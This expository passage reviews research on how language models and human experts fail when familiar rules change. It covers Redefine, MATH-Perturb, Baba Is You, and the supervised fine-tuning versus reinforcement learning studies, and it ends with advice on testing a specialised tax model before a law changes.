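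How familiar the new base was also mattered. When GPT-4 answered without writing out its steps, it scored 82 per cent in base 8 but only 23 per cent in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Wu and colleagues think this is because base 8 is more common in the text that models learn from. Adding sixteen worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 39 to 88 per cent, so it could recover much of the initial loss without retraining.

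A low score doesn't by itself show that the old rule caused the errors. A model that answers 62 has probably added in base 10, but one that answers 64 has made an ordinary arithmetic error. To distinguish habit from general weakness, researchers can ask the model to choose between the answer under the old rule and the answer under the new one.

### When π is 462

One such test, called Redefine, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners from 99 entries. A Redefine prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the old one. In every model family tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

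This is probably a crossover. The contest didn't score the same questions under the usual definitions, but a larger model is unlikely to know less about π than a smaller one. It is less clear whether the smallest models were following the new rule. A small model might pick 4 just because 462 appears in the prompt, like a bridge novice who makes the right play without understanding why.

McKenzie and colleagues think that a model draws on both its training text and the prompt, and that larger models rely more on the training text when the two conflict. In another winning task, the model had to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word. For example, it was told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", where the usual word is "fonder". GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model, although it was newer and stronger.

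*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* found a similar problem in programming. The 2023 study swapped the names of two standard Python functions, so that `print` measured length and `len` printed. Large models still favoured the usual code, even though the swap had made it wrong.

Wei, Kim and colleagues later ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM model used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again, much as grandmasters got past the familiar mate that stopped ordinary chess experts. But Redefine, the task closest to a deep rule change, wasn't among the six.

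| Percentage correct, by number of parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, after one solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Familiar sayings | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Familiar sayings, after one solved example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |

With two options, guessing would score about 50 per cent. The largest model's score of 44.1 on Redefine is a little lower, and with more than 1,200 questions the difference is unlikely to be chance. A model that had failed to understand the new definition and guessed would have done better, so the old definitions seem to have misled it.

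However, one solved example raised the largest model's score on Redefine by 25 points and lowered the smallest model's by 7. Unlike the largest model, Marchant's tax practitioners did worse when given aids. The largest model could follow a new definition well enough once an example made clear that it should.

In a later study, *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models were less accurate and showed more false confidence. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but didn't stop models from reverting to the values they had memorised.

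### Problems that look like old ones

A redefined constant is stated explicitly, but an edited textbook problem may differ from the original by only a few words, so a model must notice the change before it can adapt. For example, five people can sit in a row in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. With six people, the same method correctly gives 720. But if the five people sit at a round table, and turning the whole arrangement doesn't count as a new one, the answer is 24, while the familiar method still gives 120.

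*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes both kinds of edit to competition-style mathematics problems. The original method still works on the simple set but not on the hard set. Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple set. On the hard set, it corrected some errors but caused others, and most models gained less than 5 per cent overall.

Showing the original solution as an example both corrected and caused errors at higher rates in larger models. It misled them at a rate of 18 to 40 per cent, compared with 4 to 15 per cent for small models. These percentages appear to be shares of the errors each model had made without the example, so the higher rates may not mean that stronger models are easier to mislead. Suppose a strong model makes 30 errors without the example and a weak one makes 80, and the example adds 9 errors for the strong model and 8 for the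 weak one. The rates are then 30 and 10 per cent, although the number of new errors is almost the same. The example may therefore have caused no more new errors in the strong models than in the weak ones. Its net effect was small for most models of either kind.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on elementary-school-level problems with subtly edited conditions. Even after the researchers tried several remedies, including solved examples of other edited problems, models scored more than 30 per cent lower on the edited problems than on the originals. The examples did help, as they had in base 9. The originals are so easy that a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap is an average, so it doesn't show whether better models lost more than weaker ones.

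In 2025, researchers also began to report this kind of failure in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an edited version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it is old enough, so the number of pairs grows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8... The edited version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model that did not write out long reasoning answered correctly. The reasoning model wrote that the literal reading was trivial, interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily", and gave the usual series.

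The model with more elaborate reasoning did worse on this puzzle, but this is only one example. The error is also fairly understandable, because few people would set a puzzle about rabbits that can't breed, and a reader might suspect a misprint. The researchers tried to limit such misunderstandings by adding instructions to some puzzles, such as a request for the simplest valid solution.

More recent tests make reasoning look better. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared well-known probability puzzles with versions that kept the mathematics but disguised the story. The worst performers included GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4, all running without step-by-step reasoning. Some stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, which was an advantage because the mathematics hadn't changed.

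One puzzle in the set, a variant of the Monty Hall problem, changed the right answer as well as the story. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. If the host offered a switch only to contestants who had already picked the car, switching would always lose, although the scene would look the same to the contestant. The variant in the set also made staying the right choice, but several models still answered "switch".

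Recognising the source can help or hurt, depending on what the editor changed. Written reasoning also seems able to do either. It can help a model work out the structure beneath an unfamiliar story, but it can also lead the model to explain away a condition that doesn't fit a familiar one. We would need many more puzzles with reversed answers, and each model's results on both versions of each puzzle, to tell which happens more often.

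### Walls that don't stop anyone

The best recent comparison of strong and weak models uses the puzzle game Baba Is You, whose rules are sentences made of words on the board. "Wall is Stop" means that walls block the player. If the player pushes "Stop" away, walls no longer block anything, and if the player replaces it with "You", the player controls the walls.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, tested models on 45 levels whose rules matched common sense and 45 whose rules contradicted it, for example by making lava safe. In one condition, the models chose moves directly. In another, they wrote a short computer program to solve the level. These are the percentages of levels solved under ordinary and contradictory rules:

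| Player | Choosing moves directly | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 → 13 | 71 → 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 → 13 | 69 → 31 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 18 → 13 | 40 → 31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16 → 7 | 53 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13 → 7 | 62 → 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 2 | 13 → 11 |

People who had watched a tutorial video solved 96 per cent of the ordinary levels and 82 per cent of the contradictory ones.

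The two best models lost far more than the others when they chose moves directly, and they ended level with DeepSeek. Gemini also lost the largest share of its starting score, 79 per cent, though by a small margin. Researchers reported the same pattern for the bridge experts, except that those experts kept a lead.

When the models wrote programs, Gemini fell from 32 levels to 14, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 28 to 24. Gemini's starting lead of four levels could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that the two began about equal and Gemini finished behind. The smaller Qwen model did much worse than the larger one on the contradictory levels, so these results don't suggest that weaker models cope better in general.

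This conflicts with part of what Xu and colleagues conclude. They argue that larger models resist contradictory rules more, and they base this on a separate test of the next word a model would predict. They measured

ΔP = P(word that fits the stated rule) − P(word that fits the usual meaning).

A negative ΔP means the model's predictions favor the usual meaning. With rules in ordinary English, ΔP was −0.18 for Llama-3-70B, lower than for the 8-billion-parameter version. So larger models showed more pull toward the usual meaning in their predictions. Llama-3-70B's ΔP rose to +0.29 when the same rules were written as computer code. But the larger Qwen model solved more levels than the smaller one under contradictory rules in both conditions. A model can therefore show a stronger pull toward the usual meaning and still play better, as a human expert might.

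Writing the rules as code reduced the harm from changing a deep rule, even though it alters only the rule's surface form. In code, "wall" is closer to an arbitrary label than it is in an English sentence, where it carries associations from the model's training text.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B further for this game, using about 600 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same board under contradictory rules, with the correct program for each, so the model couldn't get both right by looking at the objects alone. With a conventional search program choosing the moves, the model solved 93 per cent of ordinary levels and 76 per cent of contradictory ones. After ordinary training without the contrasting pairs, the same system solved 89 and 60 per cent.

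Comparing the specialised system with Gemini would be unfair, because only the specialised system had the search program. Comparing the two training methods is fairer, though the gap of seven levels between them under contradictory rules could still be due to chance. The gap fits Hatano and Inagaki's idea about varied practice. Specialising a model doesn't have to tie it to one set of rules if the rules vary during training.

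Both Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, so we shouldn't assume that the newest ones would repeat these results.

### Knowing a rule without using it

GPT-4 could state the new compass directions and then place objects by the old ones. A test with pictures found something similar in 2026. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) supplied eight models that can interpret images with a picture and a scale, then changed the scale. If a picture shows a car and the prompt makes everything ten times larger, the answer for the car's length should be ten times larger too. We can write the response as

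answer ∝ scaleˢ,

where s is 1 for a model that follows the scale fully and 0 for one that ignores it. For four of the eight models, s was typically about 0.7, so a tenfold change in scale multiplied the answer by only

10^0.7 ≈ 5.

All eight models responded only partly. Their bias toward normal sizes seemed stronger when the objects were easy to recognise, as we would expect if the models had learned how big such objects usually are.

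The researchers also tested knowledge of a physical law separately from its use. The distance a sliding block takes to stop doesn't depend on its mass, if its starting speed and the friction coefficient stay the same. Two models got this right when asked by what factor the distance would change. But when they were asked for the new distance in metres, changing the mass altered their answers by more than 10 per cent in 95 per cent of cases for one model and 77 per cent for the other.

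Another check rewrote the reference length of 1 cm as 10 mm. The two lengths are equal, but only 13 to 30 per cent of answers stayed the same, and 40 to 58 per cent changed by more than a factor of two. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model this sensitive to units may respond poorly to a new scale for reasons unrelated to habit. As in the Atari experiments, a large loss after a deep change is less informative when surface changes also cause large losses.

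Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, objects more generally to counting correct answers, because the count doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recalled, or where its reasoning went wrong. Zhang proposes a four-stage diagnosis instead. The same objection applies to tests of law, where a model may be wrong because it has never seen a new statute, misreads it, or reads it correctly but still applies the old one.

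### When the law changes

Suppose a legislature stops businesses from deducting repair costs in their first year of trading, and a language model then tells a new café that it can deduct the cost of mending its oven. To find out what went wrong, a researcher could ask the model the same question with and without the text of the new law, and separately ask it to explain what the text requires.

| What the model does | Likely problem |
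|---|---|
| Answers wrongly without the new law but correctly with it | It didn't know the law had changed |
| Can't explain the new law when given the text | It doesn't understand the new rule |
| Explains the new law correctly, then allows the deduction | The old rule overrides the new one |
| Explains the new law correctly, then makes an unrelated mistake | It is weak at this kind of legal analysis |

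Only the third result resembles what Marchant and colleagues think happened to the most experienced tax practitioners. A model that lacks the new law is more like an adviser who hasn't heard about the change.

Some legal benchmarks already test recalling a rule separately from applying it. *GPBam* (2026) is based on exams in German public law. In one task, models recite a provision word for word, given its number. In another, they write an essay on a case, either from the facts alone or with legal material supplied. One version supplies the full text of every provision cited in the sample solution, so a poor essay can't be due to forgetting the law. Thirty-two models did the recitation task and wrote essays from the facts alone, and seven also wrote essays with supplied material. The benchmark uses real provisions, so the supplied text matches what a well-informed model already knows. To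 test whether old knowledge gets in the way, researchers could supply an amended provision that reverses the answer.

Other legal results mainly concern ignorance of the law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether the laws and sections they cited from memory existed. The 13 proprietary models almost never invented citations. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, invented 19.2 per cent of its checked citations, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal invented 19.4 per cent despite specialising in law. But a low rate of invention doesn't show that a model follows current law, because it can apply a repealed section without inventing anything.

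We also can't tell from that comparison what specialisation did to OpenThai 2.0 Legal, since Qwen3-8B may differ from it in other ways. Researchers would need to compare OpenThai 2.0 Legal with the general model it came from. The same kind of comparison would be useful for *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models specialised in law. These models are trained partly to reproduce a provision's original text from its name or number, because an error in the text could spoil all the reasoning that follows. This training is sensible while the law stays the same, but after a legislature amends a provision, the model has been trained to reproduce wording that is now wrong.

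It is unclear whether this practice makes an amendment in the prompt harder to follow. *MATH-Perturb* proposes that simple further training on a narrow range of problems would make models worse at problems whose method has changed, but the Baba Is You experiment suggests that the range of training problems matters more than the specialisation. A legal model trained on old and new versions of the same statute, with a case whose outcome differs between them, might follow an amendment better than a general model.

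Scoring such a test needs care because following the prompt isn't always right. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), researchers altered dates, jurisdictions and the relations between legal concepts to create legal texts meant to lead a reader to the wrong answer. A model that ignored the text and relied on what it had learned would do well on that test and badly on one with a real amendment. Lawyers must both accept a valid change in the law and reject a document that misstates it. A fair test of rule-following should therefore make clear that the new law is genuine and in force.

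Real amendments can also make a stronger model seem more flexible than it is, because it is often newer and may have read the amended law during training, while the older, weaker model read only the previous version. An invented statute avoids this problem because neither model can have seen it, but a model may mistake an invented rule for an error, as may have happened with the infertile rabbits. Using both kinds of change would help. If a specialised tax model did worse than the general model it was built from on both real and invented changes, and its extra errors were the answers the old law would have required, that would be good evidence that specialisation had caused the harm.

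## Do the human findings predict sudden failures in specialised AI?

The bridge and tax studies may seem to tell us what will happen when the rules change for an AI system that developers have specialised for one field. The argument has four steps:

1. Human experts lose more than novices when a deep rule changes.
2. This happens because practised procedures override the new rule.
3. Specialised AI systems rely on comparable procedures.
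4. Specialised systems should therefore lose more than general ones, and lose it suddenly.

The claim about human experts rests mainly on one bridge experiment, and reliance on practised procedures is not the only possible explanation. The conclusion about sudden failures also goes beyond the human evidence, because neither study measured how suddenly performance fell.

### Is human expertise fragile?

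In the 1980s, companies were building expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human experts. Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989) reported in *PERFORMANCE =/= BEHAVIOR* that developers of these systems repeated a claim that human expertise is fragile, meaning that changes to a task can ruin an expert's performance. The researchers warned that expert systems might inherit this fragility, and ran an experiment to find its source.

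The experts were three production schedulers with 6 to 20 years' experience, and the novices were six undergraduates. Each person moved magnetic cards on a board to repair a two-week factory schedule after a disruption, such as a machine shutting down for eight hours. The researchers filmed them thinking aloud as they worked. The task simplified the schedulers' real work, so they couldn't use some of their usual methods.

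The researchers analysed four tasks, and the schedulers were clearly faster on only one of them, taking about 1 minute while the students took 3.6. On the hardest task, the schedulers took 15.5 minutes and the students 17.2, which isn't a significant difference. The groups also didn't differ significantly in the number of moves or the quality of their schedules.

The schedulers and students worked very differently, though. On the hardest task, all three schedulers began at once with the same sensible strategy, while the students tried moves and undid them. The schedulers had trouble later, when they had to fix the conflicts this strategy left, and the most experienced one struggled most. At the factory he could shorten or lengthen a job to make it fit, but the cards had fixed lengths. He knew this but kept proposing to change them. He also thought that two cards representing one split job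 were two different parts, and he tried to obey factory restrictions that the researchers had dropped.

His comments support the idea that old procedures persist after a person learns that they no longer work. But they come from one man, and the experiment can't show that the change hurt experts more than novices, because nobody did the unaltered task. With only three experts, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the groups performed equally well.

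Huguenard and colleagues concluded that the failure was "localized", meaning that particular pieces of knowledge stopped working while the rest remained usable. If an AI system inherited this fragility, we would expect it to get the affected cases wrong but remain competent at others.

### Do specialised models keep using the old rule?

Developers often specialise a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari programs. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with each method under one rule and tested it under another.

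In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, so a king, a six and two fours gave 10 + 6 + 4 + 4. In the test, a king counted as 13, and that sum no longer worked. The model had to find something like 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In a navigation task, it learned to give compass directions and then had to give turns to the left or right. The prompt stated the new rule each time. These are the percentages correct under the new rule:

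| Task | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the old rule made the model worse at the new rule than it had been before training, which is negative transfer. Reinforcement learning on the old rule made it better at the new one. Specialisation can cause this harm, depending on how the model is trained.

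*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fine-tuned model's errors were the old answers. The researchers used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, one model's success rate fell from 98 per cent to zero. When they kept the new names in the prompt but accepted only the old ones as answers, it scored 93 per cent, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names.

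Renaming the moves is a surface change, and bridge experts handled surface changes easily. The card game is a better test of a deep change. When face cards counted as 5 instead of 10, one model's score fell from 71 per cent to zero, but it scored 68 per cent when the researchers marked its answers by the old values. A second model's score fell from 61 to 23 per cent, but it scored only 1 per cent by the old values, so its errors must have had a cause other than using those values.

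Lin and colleagues largely removed the problem by varying the rule during training and stating it each time. The Sokoban model then solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with unfamiliar names for the moves. In the card game, varying the rule wasn't enough on its own when face cards counted as 12, a number larger than any in training. The first model scored 10 per cent, but 90 per cent when its training examples also included written reasoning. The researchers used test results to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so these figures may be slightly too high.

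*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why variety matters. In a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning carries over to new problems if the methods they need were common enough in the training data. Longer training on one rule can make performance on new problems worse. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) repeated the comparison by Chu and colleagues and found that performance under changed rules peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell. Reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss.

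These models are small by current standards, but they show that a specialised system can do what the scheduler did, and do it far more consistently. They don't show how the system's performance would fall if a rule changed gradually.

### A slope or a cliff?

Suppose researchers test two systems on five versions of a task, from the usual rules (0) to the most altered (4):

| Degree of rule change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
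|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| System B | 90 | 89 | 88 | 52 | 50 |

System A declines gradually, while System B has a competence cliff, losing 36 of its 40 points between degrees 2 and 3. A study that compared only the usual rules with the most altered ones would find a 40-point loss in both. The bridge experiment compared the usual game with altered ones but didn't grade the depth of the changes, so we can't tell whether its experts resembled A or B.

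System A's falling scores give users early warning. System B looks safer at degree 2, where it leads by 18 points, but it fails after one more change of the same size.

Averages can also hide sudden drops. Four experts might each score 90 up to some point and 50 from then on, with the first dropping at degree 1, the second at degree 2, and so on. Their average scores would be 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, the same as System A's, even though each expert's score dropped suddenly. Researchers would need to look at each person or model separately to see these drops.

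Nor does an overriding habit necessarily produce a cliff. Let f be the share of cases in which the new rule changes the right answer. A system that gets 90 per cent right under the old rule, and never stops using it, will score about

90 × (1 − f).

The score is 67.5 if the rule changes a quarter of the answers and 45 if it changes half. It falls in proportion to the share of answers changed, even though the system has learned nothing about the new rule. The failures could still happen suddenly, since a law that takes effect on 1 January changes all the affected answers on that day.

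A sudden failure needs some further cause, such as many parts of a skill depending on one that fails. Kilov describes how this happens in software when one component accepts only a certain range of inputs, the range changes, and errors spread through everything built on top of it. He speculates that human skills might become brittle in a similar way.

### Experiments with graded changes

In the closest human study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three OpenAI models letter-string puzzles using alphabets in which 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved. A simple puzzle might be to advance the last letter of *i j k l* by one. The usual answer is *i j k m*, but if *e* and *m* have swapped places, it is *i j k e*.

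On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well however many letters had moved, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse. The models sometimes answered using the ordinary alphabet, which people very rarely did. People's lifelong familiarity with the ordinary order therefore caused neither a gradual nor a sudden decline in their performance on these puzzles. But the study had no novices, since everyone in it knew the alphabet, and people could look at the new order while they worked.

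Studies of AI alone have found both gradual and sudden declines. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested 336 climate emulators, specialised programs that imitate parts of a climate model. Their errors grew systematically as conditions moved further from the training data, with some exceptions. However, the researchers fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the error. On that scale, a straight line means that each step multiplies the error by the same amount (for example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16), so performance actually worsens faster with each step. Fitting one line to many emulators could also hide sudden failures in individual ones.

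*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the same small model, which predicted numbers from examples, could decline gradually or sharply depending on what the researchers changed. Its error was 0.229 under familiar conditions. As the researchers enlarged the numbers it had to predict, the error rose gradually to 0.792 at ten times the usual scale. When they widened the range of inputs instead, the error reached 0.768 at only three times the usual scale and then levelled off, close to the error the model would have made by always answering zero.

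The size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much a model's performance will drop, either. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a specialised tumour-classification model on images from two outside sites. Both sets differed greatly from the original site's images, but the model did substantially worse on only one.

The clearest collapse in a language model came from giving it too many rules at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) fitted an equation to performance with up to 128 rules. With 256, all nine requests produced answers that had completely lost their structure. The researchers left these answers out of the fit, so the equation can't show where the collapse begins. The experiment added rules rather than reversing a familiar one, so it shows that sudden failures can happen but not that old habits cause them.

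Most of these studies also changed the inputs instead of the rules. A pathology model, for example, may fail because images from another hospital look different. A tax reform, by contrast, can change the right answers even when clients ask the same questions.

### Where AI differs from a human expert

Expert systems also failed in a different way from the scheduler. Suppose a system for approving loans has rules about income and debt but none about a borrower who has just won the lottery. It will apply its ordinary rules and may refuse her. If it does, the mistake happens because nobody wrote a rule for her case, not because an old rule overrode a new one.

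*Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995), a review for builders of expert systems, describes the human advantage in such cases. You can predict where someone will be on Friday night from their habits, but not if they have just broken a leg. People seem good at noticing these rare but decisive facts, while statistical models built from past cases miss them. Some studies of loan officers support this. Here, the expert copes better than the program, so human inflexibility can't be the reason the program fails.

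Engineers can also delete an obsolete rule from an expert system. This is impossible with a bridge player and hard with a neural network, but a language model's users can state the new rule in the prompt, which usually works. *BLT* (2023) tested whether models could return a section of US law from a prompt containing an amended version. In 1,000 attempts, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 returned the old wording 17 times, presumably from memory. Specialisation may help with this kind of task. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to look up passages in legal text raised its accuracy at finding a cited passage in invented statutes from 38 to 100 per cent.

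Retraining or replacing a model is quicker than training a new generation of tax advisers. But retraining can make a model worse at what it already does well. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a new kind of text caused more forgetting of the original kind when the two differed more. A tax model may still have to apply the old law, because disputes about earlier years can continue long after a reform.

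Another difference is that one model can serve thousands of offices. Suppose that each of 1,000 human advisers independently has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding a new rule. The number who get it wrong will rarely be far from 100. If 1,000 offices share one model with the same 10 per cent chance, there is a 90 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 10 per cent chance that they all do. The expected number of errors is the same, but a shared model can fail everywhere on the same day. Real advisers aren't fully independent, because they attend the same courses and read the same guidance. A shared model is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches every office.

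### Does generality remove the problem?

One argument for expecting brittleness in any specialised system is that skill often comes from exploiting regularities. According to Huguenard and colleagues, the schedulers were efficient because their methods relied on the factory's unchanging rules to skip a long search. A neural network trained under fixed rules can take the same kind of shortcut, as the Sokoban model did, so the argument doesn't require brains and computers to work alike.

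The opposing view is that a more capable, general system can work out what a new rule requires. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) defends this view against earlier results with shuffled alphabets, including some by Lewis and Mitchell. It argues that GPT-4 struggled because the puzzles required counting positions in a list, not because the model relied on the familiar alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it used only to find those positions, its performance rose to roughly the human level.

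That explains those puzzles well, but not every failure. Counting can't explain why a fine-tuned model writes "up" when prompted to write "1". A general model can also have habits to overcome, since it may have read the old tax law thousands of times. In the Baba Is You experiment, the strongest general models lost the most when they chose moves directly.

The prediction that specialised systems fall further than general ones therefore holds for some training methods but not others. Knowing that a system was trained narrowly with one fixed rule is a much stronger reason to expect trouble than knowing only that it is specialised.

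### What to measure before a known rule change

Suppose a government announces in June that a tax deduction will end in January. A firm that uses a specialised model has six months to test it, and should score affected and unaffected cases separately. If the model gets 95 per cent of unaffected cases right but only 40 per cent of affected ones, and one case in twenty is affected, its overall score is

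0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 40 = 92.25.

That is less than 3 points below 95, even though most of the affected clients would get bad advice. As with the legal models, the firm should check whether the errors follow the old law and compare the model with the general model it came from. It should also give the same cases to its human advisers.

To look for a sudden drop in accuracy, the firm could group cases by how many reasoning steps the new law changes, from none to four. If accuracy collapses at three, people can handle those cases. Each group needs enough cases to distinguish a real drop from chance. Chance would typically shift a gap like the one between 88% and 52% by about 6 percentage points with 100 cases in each group, and by about 19 with ten.

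Detecting rare errors takes more tests. Claude 2.1 returned the old law 1.7 per cent of the time. A model with that error rate would have an 18 per cent chance of passing all of 100 tests, and a less than 1 per cent chance of passing all of 300.

Some test cases should still fall under the old law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the applicable version generally depends on when the relevant events happened. A model that applied the new law to everything would look perfectly flexible in a test with only new cases, but it would give wrong answers about older ones, such as last year's tax return.

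The firm should test the whole system, including any documents it retrieves. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) notes that retrieval is now the standard way to give a model new information without retraining it. But the firm's document library may still contain old guidance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents made models change answers they had previously got right. Larger models did better when told explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying, so the firm could test its library with and without such dates.

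A model does less damage if it recognises when it can't answer, and researchers can measure this too. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 engineering problems about beams, including 20 with a flaw that left one quantity without a valid answer. Under the ordinary instructions, declining that quantity also meant withholding three valid answers, and the model rejected only 3 of the 20 flawed quantities. After the researchers reworded the instructions, it rejected 10. When it could accept or decline each quantity separately, it rejected 14 and no valid ones. A firm should therefore let its model decline one part of a question and answer the rest.

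Automatic warnings may not be enough. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a way to make a sudden drop in performance more gradual, by shifting from a model's own prediction to a cautious fallback as a measure of unfamiliarity rises. This should help when the inputs look strange. But a question about repairing an oven looks the same in December and January, so someone has to tell the system the date, because a warning that depends only on unfamiliar inputs won't go off when the deduction ends.
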